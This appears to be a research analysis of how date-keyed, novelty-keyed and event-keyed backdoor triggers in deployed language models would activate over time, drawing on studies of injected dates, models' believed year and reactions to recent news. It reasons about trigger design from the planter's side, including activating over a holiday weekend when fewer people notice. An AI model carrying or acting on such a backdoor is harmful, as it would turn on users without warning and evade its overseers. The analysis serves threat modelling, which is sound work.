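
Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found that the default templates of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss insert a date, while the template of Alibaba's Qwen3 does not. But when they used Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, it gave the date as 10 July 2026. They had left the system prompt empty and given the model no tools or internet access, so they concluded that the provider had added the date on its servers. A model may therefore receive a date even if its template doesn't insert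 one.

OpenAI also adds the current date to the input of its commercial models. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports asking GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use its models. GPT-5 returned the correct date, even after he supplied his own system prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a date in GPT-5.1's input too. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin described a system prompt that is always present in GPT-5.4 and contains the current date and a cutoff more than a year too early.

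OpenAI's practice has changed over time. In a forum thread about an earlier model, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, the company confirmed that it appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's instructions. Its explanation, which mentioned only the cutoff, was that the model was more likely to make mistakes about the previous year's events without the sentence.

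According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, its web and mobile apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation, but updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. A business that builds on the API presumably has to supply the date itself. In another version of the page, Anthropic leaves the date out of its description and adds that some chats use prompts it does not publish.

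| Model and route | Date in the input by default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, own template | Yes, but it may be wrong | Template, users' reports |
| gpt-oss, own template | Yes, the conversation's start date | Template and documentation |
| Qwen3, own template | No | Template |
| Qwen3 through OpenRouter | Yes, in July 2026 | Model's answer |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's API | Yes | Models' answers, a user's report |
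| Claude apps | Yes | Anthropic's documentation |
| Claude API | Not from the apps' prompt | Anthropic's documentation |

These cases don't include Google's Gemini, Mistral's models or DeepSeek's, among others. Anthropic is the only major AI laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products (Willison 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*), so outsiders usually have to infer other companies' practice from their models' answers.

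The evidence also concerns defaults, so it doesn't show how many sessions contain a date. Consumer chat apps have reason to include one because users ask about today's news and next week's appointments, but a program that sorts invoices may not. An agent that isn't given the date may still find dates in emails, log files or web pages. Most of those will be in the past, so the model would have to work out that the latest one is closest to the present.

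Therefore, not every carrier receives the date. The model may still receive it in most use, because some of the largest services add the date centrally, but none of these sources measures the share of use where this happens.

### Whether a date affects a model's answers

A model could receive a date and ignore it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for this in a study of benchmark reliability, not backdoors. They gave nine open-weight models questions whose answers did not depend on the date, and varied only the date in the system prompt, setting it to each day of 2024 in turn.

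Scores changed with the date. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 7.75 percentage points. It was largest for gpt-oss-120b, at 14.4 points, and smallest for Gemma 3 27B and Microsoft's Phi-4, at about 3 points. The gap reached 7.3 points on a programming test and 6.1 points on multiple-choice questions. Asking one Llama model to reason step by step increased its sensitivity to the date. The researchers attribute this to small early changes in wording that alter the rest of a long answer.

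They also ran each test on GPT-5.1 twice a day for one week in December 2025, leaving the system prompt empty and letting OpenAI supply the date. Scores varied by up to 4 points between days but were identical within each day, which suggests that the date caused the variation.

The 14-point figure compares the two extremes of a year of runs, and typical variation was much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78 percent of the average score. Six different wordings of the system prompt produced the same variation. No date was consistently better, and two models moved in the same direction on a given date 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The changes came mainly from questions on which the model was already unsure.

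The date therefore influences a model's output even when the question has nothing to do with time. This matters for exposure because a date in the system prompt is present whatever the user asks. But the experiment doesn't show that a model takes the stated date as the present, since changing a few words seems to disturb answers just as much. It also didn't test a change of year, because all the dates were in 2024.

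### Whether a model adopts the year it receives

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) tested more directly whether a model adopts a stated year. They measured in two ways which year the model treated as current, then tried to change it.

Their associative task infers the year from grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was" or "were", and given a year in the future it should prefer "will", "is" or "are". The associative year is the first year at which the present and future forms together become more probable than the past forms:

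$$y_{\text{assoc}} = \min\{y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\}$$

If a model puts 70 percent of the relevant probability on the past tense for 2022 and 40 percent for 2023, its associative year is 2023. The declarative task asks the model for the year. The researchers used ten prompts, such as a question about the current year or a request for a story that opens with it, and averaged the years in the answers to get the model's declared year.

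They first applied the associative task to 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The associative year differed from the documented training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. Cheng and colleagues' method, which uses versions of Wikipedia, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Wikipedia method dates only a model's Wikipedia text, which is often older than the rest. A version of the associative task that included months had a slightly smaller average error, but it placed one model's present in January 2029, five years too late.

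Pretraining largely sets the associative year. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its OLMo2 models in two stages. Their associative year was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage and 2023 or 2024 after the second. Simple counts of years and verb tenses in the training text moved in the same direction.

The declared year comes from instruction training. Before that training, the smaller OLMo2 model gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts. Afterwards it answered 2023 on every prompt, matching both its cutoff year and the most common year in the instruction data. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those data, the resulting model answered 2223, although it had received no explicit instruction about the present year.

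The team then put a sentence such as "The current year is 2041" in the system prompt and repeated both tasks for each target year from 1900 to 2250. Their main results come from OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. After ordinary instruction training, it declared the right year for 50.7 percent of the targets and was off by 6.82 years on average. A second version, which had "The current year is 2023" as its system prompt throughout instruction training, declared the right year for 94.6 percent of the targets, with an average error of 0.45 years. Training with one fixed year had apparently taught it to use whatever year the system prompt gave.

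The associative year matched the target in only 1.4 percent of cases for the ordinary version and 1.7 percent for the version trained with a year, and it always stayed between 2019 and 2030. A model could therefore answer that the year was 2058 while still choosing verbs as if the present began around 2030.

Other models showed the same split but differed greatly in how often they adopted the year.

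| Model | Declared year matched the target | Associative year matched the target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

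Among the Qwen models, the three largest always declared the stated year. Among Google's Gemma models, however, the 12-billion-parameter model nearly always adopted the year, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so less than a third of the time, so size alone doesn't predict adoption. The OLMo2 results suggest that adoption depends on whether instruction training included system prompts with a year, but the researchers did not test that explanation on Gemma or Qwen.

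Each percentage is the proportion of target years for which an average over ten prompts came out exactly right, so it does not measure the share of sessions in which a model would meet a trigger. The targets also include years, such as 1900 and 2223, that no operator would state. An open-ended trigger can still fire when the model gets the year wrong. When the ordinary OLMo2-1B received 2041, it declared 2039, which misses an exact-year condition for 2041 but satisfies "2035 or later". At a target of 2029, both the declared and associative years were exactly right. Models could therefore adopt next year's date more accurately than the averages for Gemma suggest.

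Reports conflict on whether commercial models accept a stated date. GPT-5 repeated its stated date, and GPT-5.4 repeated a cutoff from its system prompt that was wrong by more than a year. But van Adrichem and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in November 2025 that a model rejected his statement that the year was 2025 as a possible trick. He gave the year in conversation, which may influence a model less than a system prompt does. Repeating a date is also easier than reasoning from it. The Vietnamese study discussed under named-event triggers found that a date in the system prompt often fails to update a model's answers.

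### Which year would a backdoor depend on?

Because a model's declared and associative years can differ, it is unclear which one a calendar-year backdoor would follow. If it followed the declared year, a stated date could activate it on the first day of the new year. A stated date would have little effect on a backdoor that followed the associative year, which depends on the pretraining data.

Internal evidence supports treating the link between year and tense as separate from the declared year. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the model's internal activity that carried the link between year and tense. When they replaced its value with the one from a prompt about a different year, the predicted tense usually changed to match. The same replacement along a random direction had no systematic effect. They found no equivalent direction for the declared year,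 and the parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

Methods for updating a model also affected its declared year and its associative year separately. Editing the weights to change the declared year left the associative year near 2020 to 2023, and editing the associative year left the declared year at 2022 or 2023. Instruction training on shifted years changed the declared year as intended, but the associative year reached the target in only one of eight models.

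None of these experiments involved a backdoor. The laboratory models trained to respond to a stated year did change their behaviour with the prompt, which shows that a stated date can be sufficient. It does not establish that every backdoor intended to depend on the year would actually depend on it. In the early layers of OLMo2-7B, the direction linked to tense responded to ordinary four-digit numbers in arithmetic much as it did to years, and only later layers separated the two. A backdoor that relied on the early representation might respond to a year-like number that was not a date, in which case it could be triggered before the year arrived.

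The rest of this section assumes that the backdoor follows the declared year, which is the case most favourable to synchrony.

### Onset when the date is stated

For carrier $i$, let $u_i$ be the share of its sessions that contain a correct current date, and let $a_i$ be the share of those in which the model adopts it. Let $b_i$ be the share of its undated sessions in which the believed year already meets the condition. If year $Y$ begins at time $t_0$, the exposure share for an open-ended trigger is

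$$p_i(t) = u_i a_i\,\mathbf{1}[t \ge t_0] + (1-u_i)\,b_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t \ge t_0]$ is 0 before the new year and 1 afterwards. The remaining sessions, in which a model has a date but does not adopt it, count as unexposed here, which holds only if its believed year is still too early.

If $b_i = 0$, exposure for a chat service that states the date in 95 percent of its sessions, with a model that adopts it in 90 percent of those, jumps from zero to about 86 percent at $t_0$. Exposure for a self-hosted model with a date in 20 percent of sessions and adoption in 30 percent of those jumps to only 6 percent. With a 5 percent threshold, both have their onset at $t_0$, but with a 10 percent threshold only the chat service has one. The threshold therefore affects which carriers activate but has little effect on when they do.

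Conversations that keep their starting date soften the step slightly. Suppose every session lasts a time $D$ and new ones start at a steady rate. When $b_i = 0$, exposure climbs in a straight line to $u_i a_i$ over the period $D$, and the onset is

$$T_i = t_0 + \frac{\theta}{u_i a_i}\,D$$

With a threshold of 1 percent and a final exposure of 50 percent, the delay is about 72 seconds for one-hour conversations and almost seven hours for agents that each run for two weeks. Raising the threshold to 25 percent would increase the delay for those agents to a week. Long-running agents are the main reason a carrier with a stated date could miss the first day.

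Apart from such cases, the onsets fall within 26 hours if each session uses the local date. Let $W$ be the combined weight of all carriers already in service that have short sessions, no earlier exposure and $u_i a_i \ge \theta$. The concentration in a 26-hour window is then at least $W$. If we assume that 70 percent of use runs on such carriers, the concentration is at least 0.70, even if their cutoffs are two years apart.

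The number of affected sessions may rise more slowly than the exposure share, because many offices close on 1 January and business assistants would handle few requests until work resumed. In 2027, 1 January is a Friday, so the first full working day in many countries is Monday 4 January. Backdoored models would enter the trigger year over the long weekend, when fewer people are present to notice a fault, and much of the business traffic would arrive on Monday morning.

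### Onset when no date is stated

Without a stated date, a model has only its believed date. For instruction-trained models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that both measures of the believed year fell within a year of the training cutoff. That year doesn't advance while the model is in use, so a model that assumes 2026 at launch still assumes 2026 eighteen months later.

A backdoored model whose believed year is fixed either meets an open-ended year condition from launch or never meets it while in service, because a new calendar year does not change its believed year. In the second case, the condition is met when the operator replaces the model with one whose believed year is late enough, so activation follows the replacement schedule.

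We can estimate the schedule from the lag $\ell$ between a model's cutoff and release and its time in service $s$. If the believed year equals the cutoff year, the first model to meet a condition for year $Y$ has a cutoff just after $t_0$ and is released at about $t_0 + \ell$. The last model to fail it has a cutoff just before $t_0$ and leaves service at about $t_0 + \ell + s$. Users therefore switch to models that meet the condition over a period of length $s$.

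With the three-month lag and thirteen months of service typical of Anthropic's recent models, a trigger for "2027 or later" would first be met in undated sessions around April 2027, and the last users would reach that point around the end of April 2028. These dates are not evidence that any of those models has a backdoor. A common retirement deadline could make some users switch models within the same few weeks, and an open-weight model that isn't given the date might never meet the condition.

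If the believed year is off by one, this estimate shifts by a year's worth of releases. If it is one year behind the cutoff year, the first users move to a model that meets the 2027 condition in about April 2028. If it is one year ahead, a model with a 2026 cutoff meets the condition at launch, possibly before 2027 has begun. Such an error is possible, since the larger OLMo2 model had an associative year of 2024 with a December 2023 cutoff, although its declared year was 2023.

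The believed year may also vary within one model. Instruction training made OLMo2's answers agree across all ten prompts, but the model assigned an average probability of only 52 to 60 percent to the year it chose. When the researchers asked about recurring events, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answers implied many different years. Instruction-trained models declined to answer 54 percent of those questions, and only 25 percent of their responses were current as of the cutoff. An undated carrier could therefore have a small, steady exposure share from launch, with no jump at any date.

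The same model can fall into both groups. If a company's consumer app gives the model the date, its onset there would be step-shaped, while the same weights in a business program that doesn't supply the date could remain dormant until a successor arrived. If both deployments count as one carrier, the app determines that carrier's onset whenever it has enough sessions to pass the threshold. Measuring them separately shows more accurately who would be affected on the first day.

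## Triggers keyed to anything newer than the training data

A model that never receives a date can't detect a new calendar year, but its users and tools can still give it text about events after its training data ended. A novelty trigger depends on the gap between that text and the training data, and this gap differs from model to model.

### The exact condition

As before, $c_i$ is the cutoff of carrier $i$, preferably the effective one. For each item $x$ in a session's input, such as a fact, a name or a software version, let $\tau(x)$ be the date on which it first became public. In its strict form, the condition is that at least one item satisfies

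$$\tau(x) > c_i$$

Whether a text is newer than the training data depends on the model. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test built from 23,777 human-written puzzles, covers nine models. The developers of six, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3, state cutoffs of 30 April 2026 or earlier. The developers of the other three, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, state June 2026. A puzzle posted on 10 May 2026 is therefore newer than the training data of the first six, but the other three may have trained on it. A puzzle from August is newer than the training data of all nine.

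A condition such as "the input mentions something from after 30 April 2026" is a calendar trigger, because it uses the same date for every model. It is equivalent to a trigger keyed to anything newer than the training data only for a model whose data end on that day. For a successor with data up to June, an article from May still satisfies the fixed date but is no longer new. A document's dates also don't always show whether its content is new. A 2015 article relabeled with a 2027 date appears to meet the fixed-date condition but contains nothing new, while a report on last week's election may have had its dates removed, leaving nothing for the condition to match.

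A model's implicit date and its knowledge of events also seem to be separate. Besides testing verb tense, van Adrichem and colleagues tried to recover the current year from factual knowledge, using either particular events or facts that change over time. Neither method gave a clear answer. A model with a clear implicit year may therefore have no equally clear boundary between events before and after its cutoff.

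### Whether a model registers what it learned last

A backdoor can respond to new material only if the model processes that material differently from what it has already learned. In related work, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025, *Fresh in Memory*) tested whether a model's internal state reflects the order in which it learned things.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, on six small datasets, one after another. Each dataset contained questions and answers about a different group of famous people, from a pool of 16,000, with an invented alias in place of each name. Some aliases were random strings and others were phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse", so the model could not use anything it had learned about the people in pretraining. The groups were otherwise similar, so the main difference between them was when the model had trained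 on them.

The researchers then asked new questions about the aliases and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. When they averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a plane, the six points lay on a straight line in training order. They also trained linear probes, classifiers that separate two sets of activations with a flat boundary. A probe could distinguish first-stage from sixth-stage aliases it had not been trained on with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes were less accurate at telling neighbouring stages apart.

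In a separate experiment with only two stages, the researchers trained the model further to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of the aliases left out of that training. A model can therefore use the information to produce an answer when explicitly trained to do so, but the researchers do not claim that models use the signal in ordinary operation.

The signal seems to depend on how recently the model was trained on a group, and somewhat on how much. Training again on one of the earlier groups moved its average to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on a group for fifteen rounds instead of five also pushed its average further that way. After thirty more rounds on all six groups mixed together, probes could still separate the first group from the sixth about 60 percent of the time. Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence did not fully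 explain the result.

The line orders the groups by when the model trained on them, not by calendar time, so a person born in the first century BC could be at its "recent" end. Pretraining usually mixes documents from different years, so the order in which a model reads them may be a poor guide to when events happened.

The findings also don't show how a model would treat an event that it never saw in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included groups that the model had not yet trained on, and those sat at the opposite end of the line from the most recent group, next to the oldest material. From the fourth stage onwards, the first group and the unseen groups were indistinguishable along that line, although a different projection separated them. In this model, unseen material therefore resembled something learned long ago more than something newer than the latest training. The unseen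 groups were also unfamiliar to the model but no newer than the others in the outside world. The experiments used artificial data and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and left open whether the same ordering arises when a model trains from scratch.

### New, invented and unfamiliar text

Work on current models suggests that they react to recent news, but react to invented news in much the same way. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed four models single passages of market news, gave them the date and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The genuine passages came from news published in the two weeks before dates between February and July 2026, while the invented ones described events that never happened.

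| Model | Genuine passages called fabricated | Invented passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 100% |
| All four | 46% | 98% |

Only one passage in each set of five was invented, so at these rates almost two thirds of the passages that the models called fabricated were real. When told that exactly one of the five was invented, the models identified it 94 percent of the time. Without that hint, a backdoor that relied on the same judgement would activate on nearly all invented news and somewhat less than half of genuine news. The test compared real news with invented news, not recent news with old news, so it doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. Asking about fabrication may also make a model more suspicious.

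Refusals to answer do not reliably show that an event is newer than the training data either. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly every question about events after its last breakpoint, but it also declined 29 percent of questions about events before February 2023, which its training data covered. Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 percent of questions about events after its breakpoint, even though it could not have learned about them.

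A model can judge some claims about new events without recent knowledge. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a check in which a model judged 800 false claims about eight events that appeared to postdate its cutoff, and gave the basis for each verdict. The model reported no reliable basis for its verdicts on 55 to 63 percent of the claims about each of four topics, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, the figure was 17 percent, because conspiracy stories about the forum were common long before the cutoff. These self-reports may be wrong, but they suggest that novelty comes in degrees, since an event can be new while most of what people say about it is old.

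Earlier models showed no drop in accuracy at the cutoff when they judged whether claims were true. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly judged about 80 percent of claims from after its cutoff, compared with 66 percent of earlier ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 80 and 73 percent. This may be because the models relied on features of the wording, such as formality and detail, which don't change at a cutoff. If so, a model can treat a claim newer than its training data the same way it treats an older one.

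### Models that dispute the present

Models have rejected true recent information in several widely reported incidents. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied that it had not happened, and Perplexity suggested that the user had seen misinformation. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff of September 2024.

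Old training data only partly explain ChatGPT's wrong answer. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked it the same question and got the right answer, because this time it searched the web. The Tow Center attributes the difference to inconsistency in when ChatGPT searches. Marcus (2026), in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, adds that Claude and Google's chatbot had answered correctly, and that ChatGPT seemed to have been corrected within hours. Models can therefore respond differently to the same news on the same day, depending on the product around them.

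In an exchange with the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Google's Gemini 3 called the year 2025 a trick, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Its pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it accepted the date once it had access to current information online. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the same reaction when the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. The model's reasoning treated that date as the future and GPT-5 as a fictional product.

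In *Gemini's hypothetical present* (2026), a user who asked Gemini 3 Pro about the news found that its visible reasoning described real search results from 2026 as satire, simulation or a test. The model even took the stated date, 12 February 2026, as evidence that it was being tested. Yet its final answers were nearly always sensible. If a backdoor depended on an internal state like this one, that state could be present even when the answer looked normal.

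Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces the habit, which it calls date confusion, to fine-tuning. The researchers measured it with 800 prompts that ask Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026. They then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's instruction data, changing only the answers. The model showed date confusion when trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on the answers that came with the data. Removing every prompt that mentioned a date had almost no effect, but replacing the answers to those prompts with ones from the other developer's data eliminated the habit. Two models with the same pretraining data and cutoff could therefore react differently to recent material if their later training differed.

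Newer models can still mistake recent dates for signs of a simulation. After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute examined why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had concluded that real websites were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that in about 1 percent of its justifications, the model cited the agreement of several sites on mid-2026 dates as a sign of an elaborate simulation, although agreement between independent sources is evidence that the sites are real.

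### Cases at the boundary

Old facts can be as unfamiliar to a model as new ones. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to check the winning numbers of a lottery draw from over two decades earlier, and it judged that they were probably made up to test it. The draw was too old to meet a trigger condition based on date, but a backdoor that depended on unfamiliarity might have activated anyway. Private documents raise the same problem, since a company's internal memo from 2019 is as absent from the training data as one from last week. If unfamiliarity were enough, most business sessions would meet the condition from the start, and timing would hardly matter.

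Fiction creates the opposite mismatch between dates and facts. A novel published in 2010 and set in 2040 mentions years later than any current cutoff, but it may well be in the training data. A story that a user writes today is new text but reports no new event. Taken literally, every sentence a user types is newer than the training data, so the strict condition makes sense only if it covers facts about the world. It is uncertain whether a planted trigger would be limited to such facts, because models mistake many real reports for fiction.

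Scheduled events are partly known in advance. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) trains models to reason as if from an earlier date. Under its rule, a model may say that an event was scheduled if that was public before the date, but not that it took place. A model with a January 2026 cutoff could have learned when the 2026 World Cup would take place, but not that Spain would win it. The distinction is less clear when someone correctly predicted the result before the cutoff, because the training data then contain the same statement as a forecast. A model might also have guessed the result, as GPT-4o may have guessed the date of the Biden and Xi meeting.

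Paleka and colleagues warn about small leaks of later information, which make the boundary uneven within one model. Suppose a model's main data end in January, and its later training includes discussion of a June event but not of a May event. Of the two, only the May event would be new to the model. Information in a system prompt works differently because it is part of the input. If an operator's instructions mention an election held after the cutoff, a strict novelty condition is met in every session that uses those instructions.

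The most common case is probably a routine document with a recent date. An invoice dated September 2026 contains no news, but its date is later than the training data of a model with a June cutoff. Google DeepMind's 800 prompts show that such a date can be enough to change how a model responds. Many operators also add the current date to the system prompt. If a date alone counts as newer than the training data, the trigger condition is met in every dated session from the day of release. Otherwise, whether it is met depends on what people and tools bring into the conversation.

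### Onset at release

Every model is released after its training cutoff, so its knowledge may already be weeks or months out of date at launch, as Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (2026) notes. A trigger keyed to newer information can therefore activate on the first day of service, in the first session that includes something from after the cutoff.

The condition can also hold before release, in any trial that uses current text. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release and that a correct date was enough to produce the odd reaction. Trials on older text would seldom meet the condition. In *Puzzling-Bench*, for example, only 254 puzzles, about 1 percent, date from May 2026 or later, and only 56 of those are in the set used to test its nine models.

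To work out when exposure passes a threshold, let $G_i(a)$ be the share of carrier $i$'s sessions in which the newest fact in the input is less than $a$ old. At time $t$, the carrier's knowledge has age $t - c_i$, so a share $G_i(t - c_i)$ of its sessions contains something newer than its training data. Let $h_i$ be the fraction of those sessions in which the model registers the material as new. If old material never sets off the trigger, then while the model is in service

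$$p_i(t) = h_i\,G_i(t - c_i)$$

The onset occurs on release if exposure is already high enough by then. Otherwise, it occurs when the model's knowledge reaches the age $a_i^*$ at which $h_i G_i(a_i^*) = \theta$:

$$T_i = \max(r_i,\; c_i + a_i^*)$$

If the model leaves service before that age, or if exposure can never get as high as the threshold, there is no onset.

Suppose 40 percent of sessions contain some datable fact, and the age of the newest one follows an exponential distribution with an average of six months, so that $G(a) = 0.4\,(1 - e^{-a/6})$ with $a$ in months. If a model is released three months after its cutoff, 16 percent of sessions on the first day would contain a fact newer than the cutoff. The table shows the onset for four values of $h$, which are the rates at which models in Zhang and Stadie's test called genuine news fabricated. These rates are only a stand-in, because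 the test involved no backdoor.

| Share of new material that registers | Onset at a 5% threshold | Onset at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | Release | Release |
| 53% | Release | About 25 days after release |
| 42% | Release | About 10 weeks after release |
| 20% | About 3 months after release | None |

Four carriers with identical cutoffs, release dates and users could therefore start months apart. If exposure is already above the threshold on release, as in most rows at 5 percent, the onset depends only on the release date. Otherwise, the cutoff matters more. If $a^*$ were four months, a model with the dates of Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released five months after its January cutoff, would start on release. A model with the dates of Claude Opus 5, which came out two months after its May cutoff, would start about two months after release.

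The system a model is deployed in also affects $G_i$. A news assistant that searches the web for every question would handle recent material in nearly all its sessions, so $G_i$ would be close to 1 from launch. Many chatbots search only when an automated system judges that a question needs it, and companies do not disclose how that judgement works, as CJR observes. When Tom's Guide asked Claude for the newest iPhone in September 2026, Claude named the previous year's model even with search enabled. Unlike a question about Maduro's capture, this one contained nothing new, so a novelty condition would have held only if a search had brought in a current page.

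If onsets follow release dates, a population's spread is the range of those dates. The thirteen Anthropic models with published cutoffs and retirement dates came out between 15 October 2025 and 7 October 2026, judging by their earliest retirement dates. If thirteen hypothetical models released on the same schedule all contained a novelty backdoor and passed the threshold at launch, the spread would be 357 days. With equal use, the busiest seven-day window would contain two of the thirteen onsets, a concentration of 0.15. Chance alone would often produce that much clustering.

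The stagger in activation depends on the models entering service at different times, so it would shrink if several developers released backdoored models in the same week. If an operator runs one model in several products, the backdoor could also activate at different times in each, because a customer service assistant and a research tool handle different amounts of recent text.

### Growth with age and reset by retraining

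Exposure to a novelty trigger grows the longer a model stays in service, because more and more things are newer than its training data. In the illustration, the share of sessions with something new rises from 16 percent at three months after the cutoff to 37 percent at sixteen months. It cannot exceed 40 percent, because the other 60 percent of sessions contain no datable fact. Most of the growth comes early, but it is still gradual unless a single unexpected event comes up in conversations everywhere at once. An assistant that mainly handles very recent text would reach its maximum within weeks, while one that works on historical archives might never pass the threshold.

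Retraining on newer data lowers exposure by moving the cutoff forward. Customers who followed Make's advice in June 2026 and replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from a cutoff about 17 months old to one about 10 months old. Under the same assumptions, the share of their sessions with something new would fall only from 38 to 32 percent. A model with a January 2026 cutoff would have lowered it to 23 percent. Switching therefore only partly reduces exposure, and the size of the reduction depends on how old the new model's knowledge is at the time, not on how recently the customer switched.

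The drop in exposure when a customer replaces a model matters only if the successor also contains the backdoor. The successor then counts as a new carrier with its own onset, often on its release day. If a customer keeps moving to such successors, exposure rises as each model ages and drops at each replacement, but not to zero.

Developers can also update an existing model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, which moves its cutoff. Because that text is newer than the model's earlier data, a novelty condition would hold during the update, whereas a condition set for a future calendar year would not. The exposure might weaken the backdoor, as further training on clean text slowly weakened some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. The comparison is loose, because their triggers were fixed pieces of text that the clean training did not include. If the backdoor survived,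 material that had activated it before the update would no longer do so, and the exposure share would start to climb again from a lower level.

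## Triggers keyed to a named, widely reported event

A widely reported event happens on the same date for every model, so a trigger keyed to one could activate all the backdoored models within days, even if their training cutoffs differ. However, the attacker must define the trigger before the models are deployed, so it cannot be keyed to a specific event that nobody foresaw.

### The foreknowledge problem

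The words that name an event may have meant something else before it happened. "January 6" was an ordinary date until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. When Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they still got pages about US politics, probably because the search engine used later knowledge to rank old pages. A model trained in 2019 would have lacked that knowledge, and a trigger set to "January 6" that year would have matched ordinary mentions of the date, such as birthdays and deadlines.

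An attacker can choose an event that has already happened, so that the training data describe it in detail. The trigger condition can then be met from the day a backdoored model is deployed, but no later event activates all the backdoored models at once.

A scheduled event has a name and a date before it takes place, so people write about it early. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests language models on Vietnam's redrawing of its provinces, which took effect on 1 July 2025. The National Assembly had adopted the change on 12 June, and the press had covered it for weeks before it took effect. Forecasts can appear years ahead. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on the prediction site Manifold Markets, open since May 2023, about whether an AI would win a medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. If any reference to the event satisfies the trigger condition, exposure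 builds up during the preparations and may pass a low threshold before the event. If the condition requires that the event has taken place, the carrier has to tell a preview from a report. The organisers may also postpone or cancel the event, and the planter cannot adjust a model that is already in service.

A description needs no name. "A large bank has failed" would cover a failure that nobody has predicted, but the planter could not know when it would come, or whether it would come at all. If such failures happen at random about once every two years, a model that serves for thirteen months has a 42 percent chance of being in service during at least one:

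$$1 - e^{-13/24} \approx 0.42$$

A looser description raises that chance but also matches more past events. A student's question about the bank failures of 2008 would satisfy this one unless the condition also required the failure to be new, and then differences between cutoffs would matter again. Carriers might also differ in whether they classify a bank rescued by the state as failed, so they could activate on different days as the story develops. Like the planter, testers don't know which events will happen, so they have no list of future events to try.

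Finally, the planter could cause the event, which would then act as the broadcast in Matsuoka's analysis. The planter could again choose the date or call the activation off. How closely the carriers start together would depend on how quickly and widely people talk about the event, which the planter does not control. An obscure event would reach few sessions, while a widely reported one would give investigators a time, a place and a possible suspect, which a calendar date does not.

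### How an event reaches a model in service

A backdoored model already in use when an unforeseen event happens has learned nothing about the event from training. Until the developer updates or replaces the model, information about the event can reach it only through its input.

News of an event reaches a model fastest when a user mentions it. *Wired*, for example, asked ChatGPT about the capture of Nicolás Maduro within hours, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. That question would satisfy a trigger that requires only a reference to the event, but the session might not satisfy one that requires the model to accept that the event happened.

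Documents and search results can also bring in an event that the user never mentioned. In October 2025, Anthropic was instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take special care to search when users asked about deaths, elections, appointments or major incidents. A question about who holds an office could lead the model to retrieve a page about a resignation that the user had not heard of. Google's search engine switches off its AI-generated summaries for some queries about developing stories and shows news articles instead, so a model behind those summaries might receive news of an event later than a chatbot would.

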